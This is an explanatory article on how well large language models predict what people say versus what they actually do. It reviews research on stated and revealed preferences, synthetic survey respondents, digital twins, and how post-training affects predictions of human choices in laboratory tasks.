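# Can language models predict what people do, or only what people say?

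## Stated and revealed preference, and how a model is made to predict people

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Much of that text records what people think, want and regret, and researchers and companies have begun to use the models as stand-ins for people. A model can fill in a survey in the role of a voter, forecast the result of an experiment, or react to a product that is not yet on sale. Developers of AI assistants also use stand-ins. An AI rater is a language model that scores or compares an assistant's answers in place of a human rater. A reward model learns from ratings to score answers, and developers train the assistant to raise that score. A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with the assistant.

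Most checks on language models used as stand-ins for people compare them with what people say. People often act differently from what they say, so a model can pass such a check and still poorly predict what they will buy, watch or keep using. "Preferences" here refers to people's preferences, not any that the models may have.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, believe or would do, in a survey or a hypothetical choice. A revealed preference is what a person's actual choices, made with something at stake, suggest they want. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938, hoping to free the theory of consumer behavior from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). Economists can observe which goods a shopper chooses over others they could afford, but they can't observe utility, the satisfaction the shopper gets from a good.

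Stated and revealed preferences often differ. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that people may say relationships matter more to them than income and then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one.

### How far actions depart from words

Psychologists measure the gap by asking people what they intend to do and later recording what they did. The standard figure comes from a 2002 synthesis by Paschal Sheeran, which pooled ten meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) covering 422 studies. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, give its result as an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and later behavior, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behavior that intention accounts for, which McDermott (2016)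 puts at 28%. For exercise, which researchers have studied heavily, the share is the same or lower. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite 23% to 28% for physical activity, while Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies and 47,548 people, or about 17% of the variation. Correlations in the individual samples they covered varied widely, from 0.04 to 0.77.

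A correlation can also overstate how much intentions affect behavior, since a person with an old habit will both intend the act and perform it. Experiments that change people's intentions and then track their behavior are a stricter test. Webb and Sheeran collected 47 of them in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). McDermott reports that raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations in these experiments raised behavior by only 0.36. The effect on behavior seems to be smaller still for exercise. Yang and colleagues cite interventions that raised intention by 0.45 and behavior by 0.15.

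Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who mean to act and do not, whom psychologists call inclined abstainers. Comparatively little comes from people who act without having meant to. In a meta-analysis that Jekauc and colleagues cite, 46% of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. Forgetting is one reason. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% did when something else divided their attention. Intentions that stay the same over time are the most likely to lead to action.

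Part of the gap between intentions and behavior is an artifact of how it is measured. Researchers often ask about a broad intention ("exercise regularly over the next six months") and then count the minutes of activity in a single week. Jekauc and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes intentions look weaker than they are. They also warn against assuming that a correlation across people holds for any one person. In a study they cite, about half of the variation in intentions to be active, and more than three quarters of the variation in daily activity, came from day-to-day changes within the same person. Many simulations start from a fixed description of a person, which doesn't include these changes.

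Economists measure the gap between stated and revealed preference as a difference in price. Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would buy something. Hypothetical bias is the difference between the price people name when they won't have to buy and the price they name when they may have to. Experimenters often use a lottery to find the second price. The participant states a price, the experimenter draws another at random, and the participant must buy at the drawn price if it is no higher than the stated one. Since the stated price affects whether participants buy but not how much they pay, they do best by stating their true willingness to pay.

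The bias is moderate for ordinary consumer goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) pooled 77 studies and found that people overstate what they would pay by 21% on average, and by more for expensive products. Estimates from valuation surveys, many of which concern public goods such as environmental protection, are larger and vary more. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of 35% to 200% from earlier meta-analyses. The top of that range, a factor of about three, comes from work published in 2001 by the economists John List and Craig Gallet. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) applied stricter inclusion rules and kept 28 studies with 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of hypothetical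 to real payment was 2.60, but the median was only 1.35, because a few comparisons had very high ratios, one above 25. The bias also grew with the amount people said they would pay. The paper's simplest model implies that a stated $10 is almost no overstatement, while a stated $32.50 is double the real payment. A later synthesis of 462 observations from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, found that people overstate by a factor of two.

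Making the question more lifelike may not remove the problem. Marketing researchers have long preferred to show people several products with prices and infer willingness to pay from their choices, because this resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that such indirect methods overstate willingness to pay by about ten percentage points more than asking directly. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with choice formats, but they used a different set of studies and a broader definition of choice, so it is unclear whether these formats reduce the bias. Morwitz reviews sixty years of marketing research in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior* and concludes that stated intentions do predict sales, though imperfectly.

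### Why behavior is not simply the truth

Behavior is also an imperfect guide to what people want. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which are a person's actual interests, and argue that inattention, passivity, misinformation and short-sighted impulses make the two differ. Their clearest evidence comes from retirement savings plans at four American companies. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. The default is unlikely to have changed what most employees wanted for their retirement.

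Limited self-control creates a subtler difficulty, which Beshears and colleagues illustrate with numbers. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives everything that is not immediate half its weight. In advance, the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so the person plans to do the task. On the day, the effort counts as 4 and the benefit still as 3, so the person puts it off. The person's tastes are the same both times, but only the plan, which is what they would have told a survey, agrees with the undiscounted comparison, in which the benefit of 6 exceeds the effort of 4.

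Whether people act on an intention also depends on money, time, opportunity and the cooperation of others, as Sheeran and Webb note, so someone who doesn't see a dentist may want to but be unable to afford it. Economists face a related problem when they infer the value of a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq and colleagues observe that the people in those jobs are not typical, and that the method assumes these workers can weigh small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly.

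Neither stated nor revealed preference is automatically better. A person's considered judgment, which is what they would endorse after reflection and with the relevant facts, can differ from both, and researchers disagree about which of the three should guide the training of AI systems. The question is simpler for prediction, because a forecast of purchases is correct if it matches what people buy, whether or not they would endorse those purchases on reflection.

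### Outcomes in order of what is at stake

Predicting people can mean predicting very different outcomes, which can be roughly ordered by how much the person has at stake.

| Human outcome | What the person puts in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | A few seconds, with no consequence | Saying that one supports a carbon tax |
| Hypothetical choice | Some thought, with no consequence | Picking one of two described products |
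| Incentivized choice | Money or effort within a study | Dividing $10 with a stranger and keeping one's share |
| Click | Attention, in ordinary life | Opening one video out of a list |
| Purchase | One's own money | Ordering a pair of shoes |
| Repeated use | Money or time, again and again | Renewing a subscription after a year |

An incentivized choice is a laboratory choice that changes what the participant is paid or must do. It may well involve more money than a click, but the click comes later in the order because it happens outside any study, among whatever options a website shows. Repeated use comes last partly because experience corrects mistakes, so a misleading advertisement can explain someone's first purchase of a product but rarely the fifth.

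### Three ways to get a prediction from a model

The simplest method is to ask for a forecast. A researcher describes the situation and asks the model, as one might ask an expert, what share of people would choose each option. In persona prompting, the researcher gives the model a description of a person, such as a 62-year-old retired nurse in Ohio, and asks it to respond as that person. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces a simulated sample. A digital twin is a persona-prompted model given detailed data on one real individual, such as their answers to a long earlier questionnaire. Both approaches use an asked model, meaning one that receives only a prompt and no training on the human data in question.

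The third way is fine-tuning. The researcher trains the model further on records of what people chose, clicked or bought, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs fit those records. An asked model doesn't need these records, but a behavior-trained model does. A behavior-trained model that predicts well for familiar products or people may still fail on new ones.

Abdel Haq and colleagues wrote pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and other respects, and asked a broadly representative sample of Americans which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs and prompted it to choose as people do, once with its output limited to a single letter and once with room to reason first. They ran the model before the human results were public so that it could not repeat published findings instead of predicting them.

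A model's stage of training also matters. A base model has learned only to predict text. When it is given a questionnaire, it continues the text, and the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word serve as its estimate of how often people give each answer. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, for instance through examples of good replies and human ratings. Abdel Haq and colleagues used only post-trained models because a base model may not respond consistently to a two-way choice. However, there is evidence that post-training makes a model's choices less like those of people.

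### How to score a prediction

Individual accuracy is the share of people whose answer or action the model gets right. It is easy to misread. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people say they will buy a product, and 150 people buy it, all of them among the 600. A model that predicts every answer correctly is 100% accurate on answers, but only 55% accurate if its predictions are used to forecast purchases. It is right about the 150 buyers and the 400 people who said no, and wrong about the 450 who said yes and did not buy. Always guessing "no" would be 85% accurate on purchases.

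The rule is still useless to a shop because it never finds a buyer. The model at least narrows the search, because a quarter of the people it marks as buyers do buy, and no one else does. An accuracy figure therefore needs to be reported with the score of the simplest possible guess and some explanation of which mistakes matter.

A separate measure compares the distribution of predicted outcomes with the distribution of actual ones, regardless of which person did what. In the example, the model predicts that 60% will buy when 15% do. A model that picked 150 people at random as the buyers would match the total exactly without using any information about them. Simulated samples can also match the real average but have the wrong spread. In variance compression, simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, so the samples lack strong opinions and unusual tastes.

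Companies and governments often want to predict what an intervention would change. A treatment effect is the average difference in an outcome between people who received an intervention and people who did not. If 15% of customers buy at the normal price and 18% buy after a reminder, the effect of the reminder is 3 percentage points. When a model predicts the effects of many interventions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects is high if the model puts them in roughly the right order and proportion. The correlation can be perfect even when the predicted sizes are badly wrong, so errors in size need a separate measure. If three messages raise sales by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points and a model predicts 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is 1. The model is a good guide to which message to send, but anyone who used it to decide whether the campaign would pay for itself would expect three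 times the actual increase in sales.

A study can also get average outcomes right and still get the effects wrong. Fitzgerald illustrates this for human experiments with a sustainability label on food. If people overstate their willingness to pay by the same amount with and without the label, the level is wrong but the effect of the label is correct. If hypothetical and real answers agree for the unlabeled product, the effect of the label may still differ between them. When he re-analyzed three experiments that varied both an intervention and the stakes, the bias in the average and the bias in the effect sometimes had opposite signs. The same reasoning applies to simulated participants, whose average answers may match those of real people even when their reactions to a change do not.

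All of these scores have a ceiling below 100%, because people are inconsistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues measured this inconsistency by showing each returning participant one pair of stories from the first round again. Suppose 80% of participants repeat their choice. Many researchers would divide a model's accuracy by that figure, so an accuracy of 72% would become 90% of what is attainable. The 80% is a conventional ceiling more than a true limit, because a model can exceed it. If everyone has a settled answer and departs from it only through random slips, which are equally likely each time, people must give their settled answer about 89% of the time to produce 80% agreement between two rounds. A model that identified every settled answer would then correctly predict about 89% of the recorded choices, and its adjusted score would be 111%.

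## Predicting survey answers and hypothetical choices

Survey answers should be among the easiest human outcomes for a language model to predict. Respondents give up nothing by answering, and models' training text includes many published poll results. Models come close on some answers, mostly overall averages for questions that pollsters ask often. They do worse on newer questions and on particular demographic groups, and they are poor at predicting how one person's answers will differ from another's.

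### How a synthetic survey works

Researchers often call the method silicon sampling, a term that the explainer *synthetic respondents* traces to a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues. They first write a profile for each simulated respondent. A short profile gives age, sex, education, income, region and political party, while a digital twin's profile may contain hundreds of earlier answers. Copying the profiles from a real survey makes the simulated sample resemble the public. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, an early test of ChatGPT, took its profiles from people who answered the American National Election Study in 2016 and 2020.

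The researcher then gives the model a profile and a question and asks it to answer as that person. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, say 60% to "support" and 40% to "oppose". How the software picks an answer depends on a setting called temperature. At 1, it draws at random with those probabilities, so about 60 of 100 simulated people with this profile will be supporters. At 0, it always takes the most probable answer, so all 100 will be. Finally, the researcher adds up the answers, often giving more weight to groups with too few members in the sample, as a pollster would.

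Giving a model demographic profiles can make its predictions less accurate. A study described in Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics, then tried to reproduce their answers with a model. Simulating individuals from demographic profiles tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall result directly. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has an interest in showing that models perform poorly, but this result compares two ways of using a model rather than a model with people.

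### Overall results and group differences

Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, tested digital twins against high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost unanimous. Earlier studies, which Pew summarized in May 2026, also found that estimates from AI stereotyped groups, represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understated disagreement.

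The polling company Verasight measured such errors, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer too. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested several approaches that are popular in the industry. A system named THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. A model may have seen many polls on presidential approval, so a good result there is weak evidence that it can predict answers to a question nobody has asked before.

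*Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026) found that synthetic samples also failed to reproduce human response patterns on non-political questions. An overall figure can be accurate even when the estimates for groups are far off, because errors in opposite directions cancel. These group errors matter to anyone who commissions a survey to learn how groups differ.

Elections offer a rare chance to check synthetic polls against what people do. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with the results of 14 Senate races. The synthetic polls typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls on the same day missed it by 6.4. With only 14 races and large errors in the real polls too, this difference is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare in another election.

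*SimBench*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, is a broader test, with 20 datasets that range from moral decisions to economic choices. Its score compares the model's predicted distribution of answers with the distribution among people. A model that spreads its prediction evenly over all the options scores 0, and a perfect match scores 100. If 80% of people choose "yes" on a question with two options, an even split is off by 30 points. A model that predicts 62% is off by 18 points, which is 40% less, so it scores 40. The best model tested scored 40.80.

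In these tests, larger models scored higher, but reasoning longer before answering did not raise scores. Scores also correlated at 0.939 with those on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models should therefore do better, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones Hu and colleagues tested. However, Morris and colleagues found that larger models were no better at predicting their polls.

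### Why simulated people are too alike

An average can hide variance compression. Suppose ten people rate a product from 1 to 5, with two choosing each rating. The average is 3 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.41. Of ten simulated people, one chooses 2, eight choose 3 and one chooses 4. The average is again 3, but the standard deviation is 0.45. A company that checked only the average would find no error in the simulation. But if it used the simulation to estimate how many people loved the product, it would conclude that nobody did, when one in five gave it a 5. Too little spread can also make simulated treatment effects look larger than they are, because researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation.

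Simulated people can be too alike within a group while the groups are too far apart. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size support a policy, a model that gives every member their group's most common answer produces 100% and 0%. Total support is still 50%, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, and all disagreement within each group disappears. This is an extreme version of the exaggerated differences and near-unanimous answers in Pew's test.

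Post-training probably contributes to the problem. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions where people are divided. An assistant has to settle on one good answer, which works when most people agree, but predicting a divided public requires estimating what share of people would give each answer.

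### Digital twins of real individuals

A digital twin should reduce these errors, since it uses much more information than a few demographic facts. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of this idea. Its twins were based on a panel of Americans who had each spent about 145 minutes answering 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers put each person's full set of answers, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt for GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article and the likelihood of applying for a job. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so the model could not have learned their results from its training text.

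The twins' accuracy was 0.748 on a measure that gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, an answer that is off by one point scores 0.75. Random answers scored 0.629, and people who answered an earlier set of questions twice scored 0.817 against themselves. The twins' score was 92% of that human score, but they covered only 63% of the distance from the random score to the human one (0.119 of 0.188). Simulated people with only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as the twins, so most of the twins' accuracy did not depend on their detailed profiles.

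The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.197 across the outcomes. This measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers, and a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The detailed profiles did raise the correlation. On a question about feeling a lack of control, they made the twins much better at ranking people, with the correlation rising from 0.105 to 0.555, but hardly any better at matching people's exact answers, with accuracy rising from 0.892 to 0.907.

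A low correlation can still be useful when the alternative is to collect new data. Peng and colleagues estimate that a conventional machine-learning model would need answers from about 180 participants in the new study to reach the correlation that the twins reached without any. The twins' estimates of the population average were less useful, with an average error of 0.352 standard deviations, about the error expected from surveying ten people.

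The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They did better on social and personality questions than on political ones, and better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In a later version of the paper, titled *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues name five distortions:

- stereotyping, or relying too much on a person's demographic group;
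- insufficient individuation, or too little difference between one twin and another;
- representation bias, or better predictions for some groups than for others;
- ideological bias;
- hyper-rationality, or answers that are more logical and better informed than people's.

These were mainly survey responses. Persona prompting also fails to predict which individual will make which choice in laboratory tasks.

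### Rating products from written reactions

Some of the best results come from comparing products instead of people. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by the statistics consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The study used 57 American surveys in which 9,300 people had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal-care product.

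A model asked for a rating from 1 to 5 often picks a number in the middle. The study avoided this by asking the model to play a consumer with a given profile and describe its reaction to the product in words. Software then converted the reaction into a list of numbers, using a method that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. It compared this list with those of reference sentences for each rating, such as one for 5 that expresses a definite intention to buy. The closer the reaction was to a reference sentence, the more probability that rating received. A lukewarm reaction might become a 20% chance of a 2, a 50% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. Averaging these probabilities over many simulated consumers gave a predicted distribution of ratings for each product.

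The method reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability. The researchers calculated the correlation between the simulated and human average ratings across products, then divided it by the correlation they would expect between two groups of real people rating the same products. For example, if two human groups would correlate at 0.80, the simulated ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.72. This is a strong result for a company that wants to narrow down a list of ideas before paying for a survey.

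The figure doesn't show whether the model can predict an individual's rating, and the correlation can be high even if all the model's ratings are too high. The figure also doesn't measure purchases, because the people in the surveys only said what they would do. A company's sales forecast based on this method can therefore be wrong because the simulation is inaccurate or because people's purchases differ from their stated intentions.

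The study also shows that a realistic spread of ratings doesn't guarantee accurate product comparisons. When the researchers left out the demographic profiles, the distribution still resembled that of human ratings, but the method became much worse at distinguishing strong products from weak ones.

### Choosing between two lives

The life-stories study offers a different kind of favorable evidence, because its choices require people to weigh income, health, work and relationships against one another. Abdel Haq and colleagues varied the details of 28 stories to create 21,270 pairs, and analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people who read the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22), while GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered directly (0.33) and about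 68% when it reasoned first (0.36).

This doesn't mean the model knows individuals better than other people do. People repeated their own choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair four weeks later. Abdel Haq and colleagues interpret this with a simple model in which people follow their true preference 70% of the time and choose at random the other 30%. They estimate that 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in an average pair. Random choices reduce that life's observed share of choices to 71%, which is 80% of the 70% of choices that follow a true preference plus half of the 30% that are random.

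Someone who always picked the more popular life would therefore agree with a random person about 71% of the time. A second person agrees less often because they sometimes choose at random and sometimes belong to the minority. GPT-5.4 was much more consistent than people and usually picked the more popular life. It identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% when reasoning, although both figures have a standard error of about 12 points. Telling the model the respondent's age, sex and family situation did not noticeably improve its predictions, and neither did adding their answers to eight attitude questions.

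The model also captured how much people value different parts of a life. The researchers estimated how much people and the model valued each of the 28 stories, in terms of income, setting aside details that varied at random, such as income and age at death. Human valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's valuations when it answered directly, and 58% when it reasoned.

The model was less accurate about how much people value single attributes. Its direct choices implied a value for longer life about 45% above the human figure, and a value for avoiding hardship at work about 31% below it. With reasoning, both values were too high, by about 127% and 75%. So although reasoning improved the model's predictions of people's choices, it worsened its estimates of the trade-offs they would make. The order of the two stories affected the model's direct answers about five times as strongly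 as it affected people's answers, and in the opposite direction.

GPT-5.4 made its choices before the human results were public, so its training text seems to contain information about people's values that no published survey had measured. However, the study measured stated preferences, since nobody received the life they chose.

### Stable results can be wrong

Rerunning a synthetic survey to see whether the result holds is not enough of a check for a company, as shown by a study by Jahn, Klinke and colleagues, summarized in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three successive weeks, with human participants and with samples generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They then checked how many of the results, across 123 variables, stayed consistent from week to week.

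Synthetic samples passed 59% of the consistency checks when a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, and 75% when respondents were generated one after another. A two-stage method, which created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86%, almost the same as the 87% for the human samples. These better methods improved agreement with the human answers much less than they improved consistency, and agreement stayed below 50% in nearly all the synthetic samples.

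Simulating more respondents doesn't correct a model's errors about the public. In a real random sample, going from 500 people to 5,000 reduces the margin of error from about 4.4 percentage points to 1.4, because chance differences between people average out. Simulated respondents all come from the same model, so an error in how it represents the public affects all of them. A synthetic survey of 5,000 respondents can therefore report a margin of error of 1.4 points and still be off by ten.

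### Training a model on people's answers

The models discussed so far were asked for predictions without being trained on the human data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, an open Qwen model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Chiron is given part of a person's record and predicts the rest. Its average accuracy across 29 test domains was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

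Of the 29 domains in which Ye and colleagues say they predict behavior, 23 are questionnaires on subjects such as personality, mental health and social attitudes. In one example, the model is given a person's views on family and work and has to predict how justifiable they consider cheating on taxes. The data do not show whether the person cheats. In five more domains, the model predicts a label attached to someone's writing, such as a Twitter user's mental-health condition.

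The last domain comes closest to everyday behavior. A language model extracts bloggers' habits, interests and values from their personal blogs, and Chiron has to infer some of these from the rest, for instance whether a blogger prefers reading or team sports at weekends. The correct answers still come from what the bloggers wrote.

Chiron also reduced variance compression but did not eliminate it. When the models estimated Reddit users' personalities from their posts, the spread of Chiron's scores was 57% of the spread in the users' own questionnaire scores, compared with 38% to 41% for the three leading models. The unmodified Qwen model, though smaller than those three, already reached 52%, so training added only about 5 percentage points.

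The gain of 9 to 11 percentage points in accuracy shows that a model can learn from many people's answers which answers tend to go together. Nineteen of the 23 questionnaires also appeared in Chiron's training data, with answers from other people, so part of the gain may come from training on those particular questionnaires. Chiron's score mostly measures how well it predicts what people say about themselves, so a model with a high score could still be poor at predicting what they do when money or effort is at stake.

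## Predicting choices in laboratory tasks

Chiron learned mostly from questionnaires, but laboratory experiments record what people do. A participant might choose a hundred times between two slot machines on a screen, divide money with a stranger, or decide whether to trust a seller. The stakes are usually small, so these choices lie between survey answers and purchases.

Only some laboratory tasks are incentivized choices. In a common one, participants choose between two lotteries, such as 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. The computer then plays the chosen lottery and adds the result to their bonus. Other tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three objects or deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, don't reward one answer over another. Large collections of experiments include both kinds, so a model's average score on them only partly reflects how well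 it predicts incentivized choices.

### Scoring a predicted probability

A model usually predicts a choice by giving each option a probability. The standard score is the negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual choice, with the minus sign removed. If a model gives option A 80% and option B 20%, it scores 0.22 when the person picks A and 1.61 when the person picks B. Researchers average these scores over all choices, and lower is better. A model that always gives both options 50% scores 0.69.

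The score penalizes overconfidence heavily. If 70% of people pick A, a model that gives A a 70% chance averages 0.61. A model that gives A a 95% chance averages 0.93, which is worse than giving each option 50%, even though both models identify the more popular option.

### What post-training does to predictions

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to compare base models with the assistants and reasoning models that developers make from them. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Each participant's session is a text containing the instructions, what the participant saw and every response in order. In one experiment, participants press one key if a string of letters is an English word, such as "bloodshed", and another if it is not, such as "bunkpunk".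 The model reads the text up to each response and predicts that response, so it can use the participant's earlier choices as well as the task.

The researchers tested three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Olmo) on participants set aside for testing. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did. The difference, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation), averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. All three averages are below 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

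The loss relative to the base model has grown with newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models improved over the same period, so newer instruction-tuned models don't necessarily predict people worse than older ones did.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also correct less often on tasks with a fixed set of options. Greater confidence alone should not cause this, because turning a 70% prediction into a 95% prediction leaves the most probable option unchanged. Post-training must therefore change which options the models favor. Overconfidence may still explain part of the loss, since post-training may lead models to put nearly all the probability on one answer, which would worsen their score even if they still favored the right answers.

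According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the loss was largest in language experiments, where it averaged 0.18. It was also high in reasoning, at 0.12, but only 0.06 in economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training the models to give correct answers then overwrites those shortcuts.

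These results have two limitations. The models had to predict each response immediately, so the reasoning models could not reason first. The comparison also requires a base model, which companies don't release for the leading closed systems.

Binz and colleagues also used Psych-201 for a large test of persona prompting. Before each session, they placed a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, along with any diagnoses and questionnaire answers on record. The interview had almost no effect on predictions of individual responses (d = −0.02 to 0.02). The effect was no larger in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to affect behavior.

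This may be partly because the model could already see the participant's earlier choices, and a person's age adds little once fifty of their choices are known. The result is therefore weaker evidence about models that have a profile of someone but no record of their choices. Digital twins are one example, and detailed profiles did make them somewhat better at telling people apart in surveys.

### Repeated games and single decisions

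Post-training can improve or worsen predictions, depending on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in games that last several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to believe a seller. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. For single decisions, the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries.

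The same reversal appeared within the bargaining game. Post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onward. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions toward behavior that people approve of or that is best according to theory. This helps with a single decision, where people often act roughly in line with theory. But over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and reward good treatment, and a model trained to give fair and cooperative answers underestimates how much they do this.

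The two studies seem to disagree about lotteries, since Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of task, including risky choice. The difference may come from their methods. Shapira and colleagues correlated the model's probability for each lottery with the share of people who chose it, and correlation doesn't penalize overconfidence as negative log-likelihood does. Binz and colleagues also gave the model each person's earlier choices, which makes even a series of lotteries more like a repeated game. Someone choosing a model to simulate people should therefore consider whether those people will be reacting to earlier events.

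### Predicting people as too rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. It compared the predictions with what people chose and with the option of higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability (a 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5). People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the higher-value option, while GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with it when the model reasoned step by step.

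Reasoning still raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's actual choices from 0.48 to 0.61. Without reasoning, the predictions were noisy, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. But reasoning made models give the same answer every time, so they predicted that everyone would choose the same option even when people were divided. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to human choices.

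People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second experiment, models had to infer someone's preferences from their choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. A simulated person who acts too rationally may therefore seem realistic to a human reader, so researchers need to check these simulations against recorded choices.

That study used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all from 2024. Newer studies mostly examine how models themselves choose, which still matters for simulations in which a model chooses in a person's place. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that leading reasoning models chose under risk in a way close to that of a rational agent who cares only about expected value.

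Other evidence comes from a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should guess 33. A player who expects others to guess 33 should guess 22. Continuing this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own guess. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) notes that most people stop after one or two steps.

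*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that larger models guess lower than smaller ones, and that beyond a certain size they reason toward the equilibrium and away from what people do. It also found that models of all sizes differ from people in games where players contribute to a shared fund. People are known to contribute less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions did not decline because the models did not revise their beliefs about the other players.

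Models can err by being too cautious as well as too rational. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of 1,307 survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to answer lottery questions as those people. Both models avoided risk more than the respondents did. One question offered a choice between a certain 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which averages 10.25, so excessive caution favors the option with the lower expected value. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and GPT-4o made opposite errors in them, so a single correction for rationality is unlikely to work everywhere.

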